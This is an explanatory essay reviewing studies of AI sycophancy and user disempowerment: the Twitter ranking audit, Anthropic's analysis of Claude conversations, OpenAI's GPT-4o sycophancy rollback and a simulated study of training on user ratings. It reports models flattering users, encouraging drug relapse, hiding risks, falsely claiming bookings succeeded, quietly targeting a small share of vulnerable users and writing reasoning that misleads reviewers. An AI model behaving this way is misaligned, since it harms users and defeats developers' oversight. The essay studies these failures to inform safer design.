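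The power to persuade is not bad in itself. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and a chatbot like that might have helped Bob. Whether deployed systems are rewarded for harmful persuasion is a separate question.

### Do clicks and ratings reward it?

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter, before it became X, that tested whether the posts that get clicks are the ones people want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked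 the person about each tweet.

Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking at a tweet. Compared with tweets in a chronological feed, the tweets it chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Twitter's own randomised experiments found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, but when asked, users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them.

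Here the same person makes two conflicting evaluations at about the same time. Someone lingers over an angry tweet and then says they would rather not see tweets like it. Moving from real-time to initial or final reward wouldn't settle this, because the designer must also choose between what people click on and what they say. The audit also doesn't show that the feed changed anyone's lasting preferences, since it recorded reactions to particular tweets and didn't follow people for months.

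Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets by how much users said they valued them. This reduced anger, partisanship and hostility, but may have created a different problem by showing people more of what they already agreed with.

For chatbots, the equivalent of a click is a thumbs-up. Participants in the flattery experiments gave the flattering answers higher marks, which suggests that training on such marks would produce more flattery. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in real use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They studied disempowerment, their term for conversations that lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really theirs, or to actions that go against their values. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript.

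The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. But the ratings were very different in conversations with signs that the harm had already happened:

| What the conversation contained | Share of positive ratings |
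|---|---|
| Potential for any of the three kinds of harm | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had made value judgements that weren't theirs | Well below average |

The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret, among other signs. People who wrote that an AI-drafted message "wasn't me" were unlikely to press thumbs-up. The study also compared different conversations, so it doesn't show that the same people first approved and later changed their minds. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues did follow the same people, but it concerned a question of fact.

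The above-average ratings for false beliefs are more worrying. They are the closest field data to the example of influenced Bob. The chatbot helped convince people of something untrue, and they rated the conversation well. Most of those who then acted on the belief still held it.

Most training doesn't use user ratings directly, however. Companies often combine a learned reward model (also called a preference model) with other signals. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They selected 360 invented conversations that were especially likely to produce a disempowering reply, such as one that takes over a moral decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model picked the best answer from samples of different sizes.

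If the preference model rewarded disempowerment, giving it more answers to choose from should have raised the rate of disempowerment, but the rate hardly changed. Claude users' raw ratings favour such conversations, whereas the company's preference model was roughly neutral, at least on these artificial examples, and so didn't protect users from disempowerment either.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a model after giving users' ratings more influence over its training. The company's two accounts of what followed are the best public evidence that a deployed system was rewarded for pleasing people in ways that were bad for them.

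According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

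OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' response.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

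On the four criteria, this failure was widespread but short. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the company reversed the change to the model within a week. Neither account measures whether users could reverse what they had done on the model's advice. People noticed the failure quickly because the change in tone was obvious. A slower change, or one that affected only a few users, might have lasted much longer.

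The accounts show that OpenAI trained a very widely used system partly on thumbs-up data, and that the company thinks this contributed to the harm. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish a comparison of the model with and without the new signal. The accounts also don't show that anyone's preferences changed.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people see through after a week, but it wouldn't help Alice, because talking her out of her health worries raises her long-term satisfaction. In its second account, OpenAI made a commitment that is more useful for her case, saying it would block a release based on testers' judgement even when user metrics look good.

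### What a model learns when ratings are the only goal

OpenAI's new signal was one of several. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model trains on users' ratings alone. They simulated the users because exposing real people to such a model would be unethical in some of the situations they studied.

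They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training that behaved well in nearly all of the situations. In each round of training, the model talked to simulated users, another language model gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the users' behalf, and an algorithm made the well-rated kinds of answer more likely. The team repeated this until ratings stopped rising. There were four settings:

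- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and liked being supported in it. The model learned to encourage them.
- In political conversations, users liked agreement. The model learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did it enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the risks so that more of them would do it.
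- In booking conversations, the model's booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of wanting the trip.

The advice setting most closely resembles the problem of changing evaluators, because the model influenced what people did, which altered how they later judged it. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up does not realistically represent typical users. All four settings involved only one or two turns of conversation, so a short horizon did not prevent the harmful behaviour, which appeared within a few rounds of training.

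Most people seeking therapy probably don't reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only some users giving exploitable ratings. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged harmful behaviour in their conversations, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

This mainly affects whether a developer would notice the harm. If the harm affects 2% of conversations, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 13% chance of seeing none of it. Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal it either, since the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original.

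The obvious remedies had limited success. Mixing existing safety data into training, up to three quarters of the total, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and instead discouraged people from booking, which is harder to catch. The trained model's written reasoning could also mislead a reviewer, because it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

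How far this applies to real products depends on how much weight they give users' ratings and how many users respond like the simulated ones. The researchers chose the 2% figure, which isn't an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable. They also wrote the situations so that harmful answers would earn the best ratings. The study shows that if such users exist and their ratings drive training, a model can find them without anyone intending it. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

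### How common is it in ordinary use?

Sharma and colleagues also analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, whether or not users had rated them. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from none to severe. The last column below applies the rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, as the paper does for its first two figures.

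| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations | Per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs of a severely vulnerable user | about 0.3% | 300,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The rates were much higher on some subjects. About 8% of conversations involving relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those involving health, had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

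Some users became convinced that organised groups were watching them after the chatbot confirmed one suspicion after another. They ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble. The chatbot usually agreed with something the user already suspected, rather than inventing the false belief, and the user built on that agreement. This makes the influence harder to recognise, because users feel they reached the belief themselves.

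The figures could be too low or too high. The study examined each conversation in isolation, so it missed people who acted on bad advice and never came back to mention it. The screening step also discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations. On the other hand, because severe cases are rare, even a low error rate could inflate the count. If the grading model wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in a thousand as severe, those errors alone would exceed the 0.076% measured. In tests against human graders, over 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of the human's, but on a four-level scale that still allows much disagreement about what is severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

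A more basic problem is that the study's definition relies on a person's authentic values. If a chatbot had changed someone's values over a year, a single conversation at the end of that year could still seem to reflect authentic values. The rate of gradual manipulation could therefore be well above or below any figure in the table.

Other chatbots may differ a lot. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models' answers sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Flattery is therefore common. Documented serious harm occurs in a small share of conversations, but the total number of cases is not small. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the potential for disempowerment rose during 2025 in the ratings data.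 Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the people choosing to leave ratings had changed.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking this. Anthropic says that researchers outside the AI companies must rely on either analyses the companies publish or public collections of conversations that lean towards casual use, and that neither is good enough. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude data. Until more outside studies like these are done, a lack of evidence about a product mostly means that nobody with access has published any.

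### Serving outdated wishes

None of these studies could have detected staleness. The flattery experiments took place in one sitting, the simulated conversations lasted one or two turns, and the analysis of Claude never linked one conversation to the next. To detect staleness, a researcher has to know what someone wanted in March, what they wanted in June, and which of the two the assistant acted on in July. The scarcity of evidence comes from how the studies worked and doesn't show that the failure is rare.

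Acting on an outdated preference is probably a common failure, since everyone's tastes and circumstances change and assistants increasingly remember what people tell them. Most cases are probably mild. If an assistant books a steakhouse for someone who has become vegetarian, that person will notice at once and correct it. The serious cases are those where the person can't easily see the old preference's effect, for instance when it influences how an assistant ranks job offers.

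A fair test of this would include both real changes of mind and cases in which the person meant the earlier instruction to hold, with a separate error rate for each. If researchers only told an assistant one preference, later told it another, and counted how often it followed the newer one, an assistant that always obeys the latest request would get a perfect score despite breaking its promise to Alice.

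Memory can also worsen sycophancy. OpenAI says it has seen cases of this in ChatGPT, though it has no evidence that it happens broadly. A system that knows more about someone can serve their current wishes better, but it can also flatter them more precisely. Deleting old preferences more often would reduce staleness but do little to prevent this flattery.

### Doing too little

Excessive caution is the failure that developers are least likely to hear about, because users don't give a thumbs-down to advice they never received. To measure the harm, researchers would have to give some people an assistant that is free to push them and others one that holds back, then compare how the two groups are doing months later. The studies above don't do this. Sharma and colleagues, for example, count it as a good result when an assistant refuses to make someone's moral decision for them, but they don't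 measure whether the person needed help.

The figures still give a rough idea of how much a ban on a whole topic would block. If 5% of health conversations have moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, a company that stopped its AI from discussing health would block 19 other conversations for each one it was worried about. Some of those 19 would not have helped anyone, but many people ask about their health because they need an answer.

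The people most at risk of manipulation may also lose the most when a system withdraws. About a quarter of conversations showing moderate or severe reliance on the chatbot involved someone whose other support had collapsed. If the system does nothing, such a person may get no response from anyone. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about emergencies, where helping users clarify their own values could do harm if it delayed urgent help.

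A company can loosen a cautious rule in a day, but the change comes too late for someone who needed encouragement last winter and didn't get it.

### Four kinds of system

The same failure can be trivial in one product and disastrous in another. The table ranks the failures for four kinds of system. The main failure and design option for each are inferred from the evidence and the earlier analysis, because none of these studies compared the three failures across products.

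| System | Failure to guard against first | Evidence for that ranking | Design option it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | Manipulation | One field audit and simulations | Stated preferences, with a penalty for drift |
| Companion or therapy chatbot | Manipulation | Field data, experiments and simulated training | Approval from a separate overseer |
| Tutor | Excessive caution | Indirect | Evaluation after the results are known |
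| Task agent | Staleness | Indirect | The latest instruction, with old preferences visible |

A recommender influences each user only slightly, but it influences nearly all of them every day. The Twitter audit found modest average effects, and people could often say that they didn't want the posts concerned, so the company could have found out by asking. Caution does little harm here, because users with a chronological feed still see posts from accounts they chose. That supports scoring posts by what people say they value and penalising drift in their preferences, which Carroll and colleagues tried on simulated users. A platform could measure the drift by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on a chronological feed. The comparison would be imperfect, because other people would still be writing posts to rank well in the algorithm.

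The case for ranking manipulation first is strongest for companion and therapy chatbots. The topics people discuss with them had the highest rates in the Claude data. Potential harm was most strongly associated with actual harm when users were emotionally attached to the AI or treated it as an authority, and companion products encourage both. This is a correlation, and Claude isn't primarily a companion, so rates in dedicated apps could be very different. People often don't notice the manipulation, and some of the damage, such as a broken marriage, is hard to undo.

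Client ratings are therefore the wrong main signal for such a chatbot, whether collected during the conversation or at the end. Initial reward could lock in the unhealthy thinking that brought someone to therapy, as Carroll and colleagues point out, and a ban on influence would defeat the purpose of therapy. That leaves a design like MONA's, with a separate overseer, perhaps a clinician, who never sees whether the client was pleased. To limit the overseer's power, clients should set the goals and review them at intervals with someone other than the chatbot.

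Later evaluation suits an AI tutor, because its job includes changing pupils in ways they resist at the time. A pupil who wants the homework answers tonight may also want to pass an exam in June, and a tutor that never causes any discomfort will let them fail. Manipulation is less of a danger, because an examiner whom the tutor can't influence will eventually test what the pupil has learned. The designer could reward the tutor for how well pupils solve new problems a month later without its help.

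Someone still has to decide which skills count. Sharma and colleagues observe that losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power over one's life, as with people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. A tutor that made every pupil practise long division for years might be following an outdated idea of what pupils need. A tutor rewarded for test scores could also gain by pushing an anxious child too hard, so the pupil and their parents need to be able to set limits.

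Task agents act on stored instructions, often while nobody is watching, so old preferences are the most likely source of mistakes. The harm depends on the task. Ordering the wrong takeaway spoils one dinner, but renewing a lease because the user liked the flat last year could cost thousands. Following the latest instruction is a sensible default, but before doing anything expensive or hard to cancel, the agent should show which older preferences it is relying on and ask whether they still apply.

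Agents can manipulate users too. When the simulated booking assistant couldn't book a flight, it could raise its rating by making the user want to stay at home. A developer can remove much of that incentive by rewarding the agent for bookings that appear in the airline's records. The developer should also compare the outcome with the user's original request, which means keeping a record of it, because a user whom the agent has talked out of a trip has no reason to complain that it wasn't booked.

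Many people now use one chatbot for all of these things, sometimes within an hour, so a company can't pick one rule per product. Alice might order dinner through her assistant and then tell it she feels hopeless about her diet. It makes sense to score the order on whether the right food arrived, but not to score the next conversation on whether Alice says she feels better.
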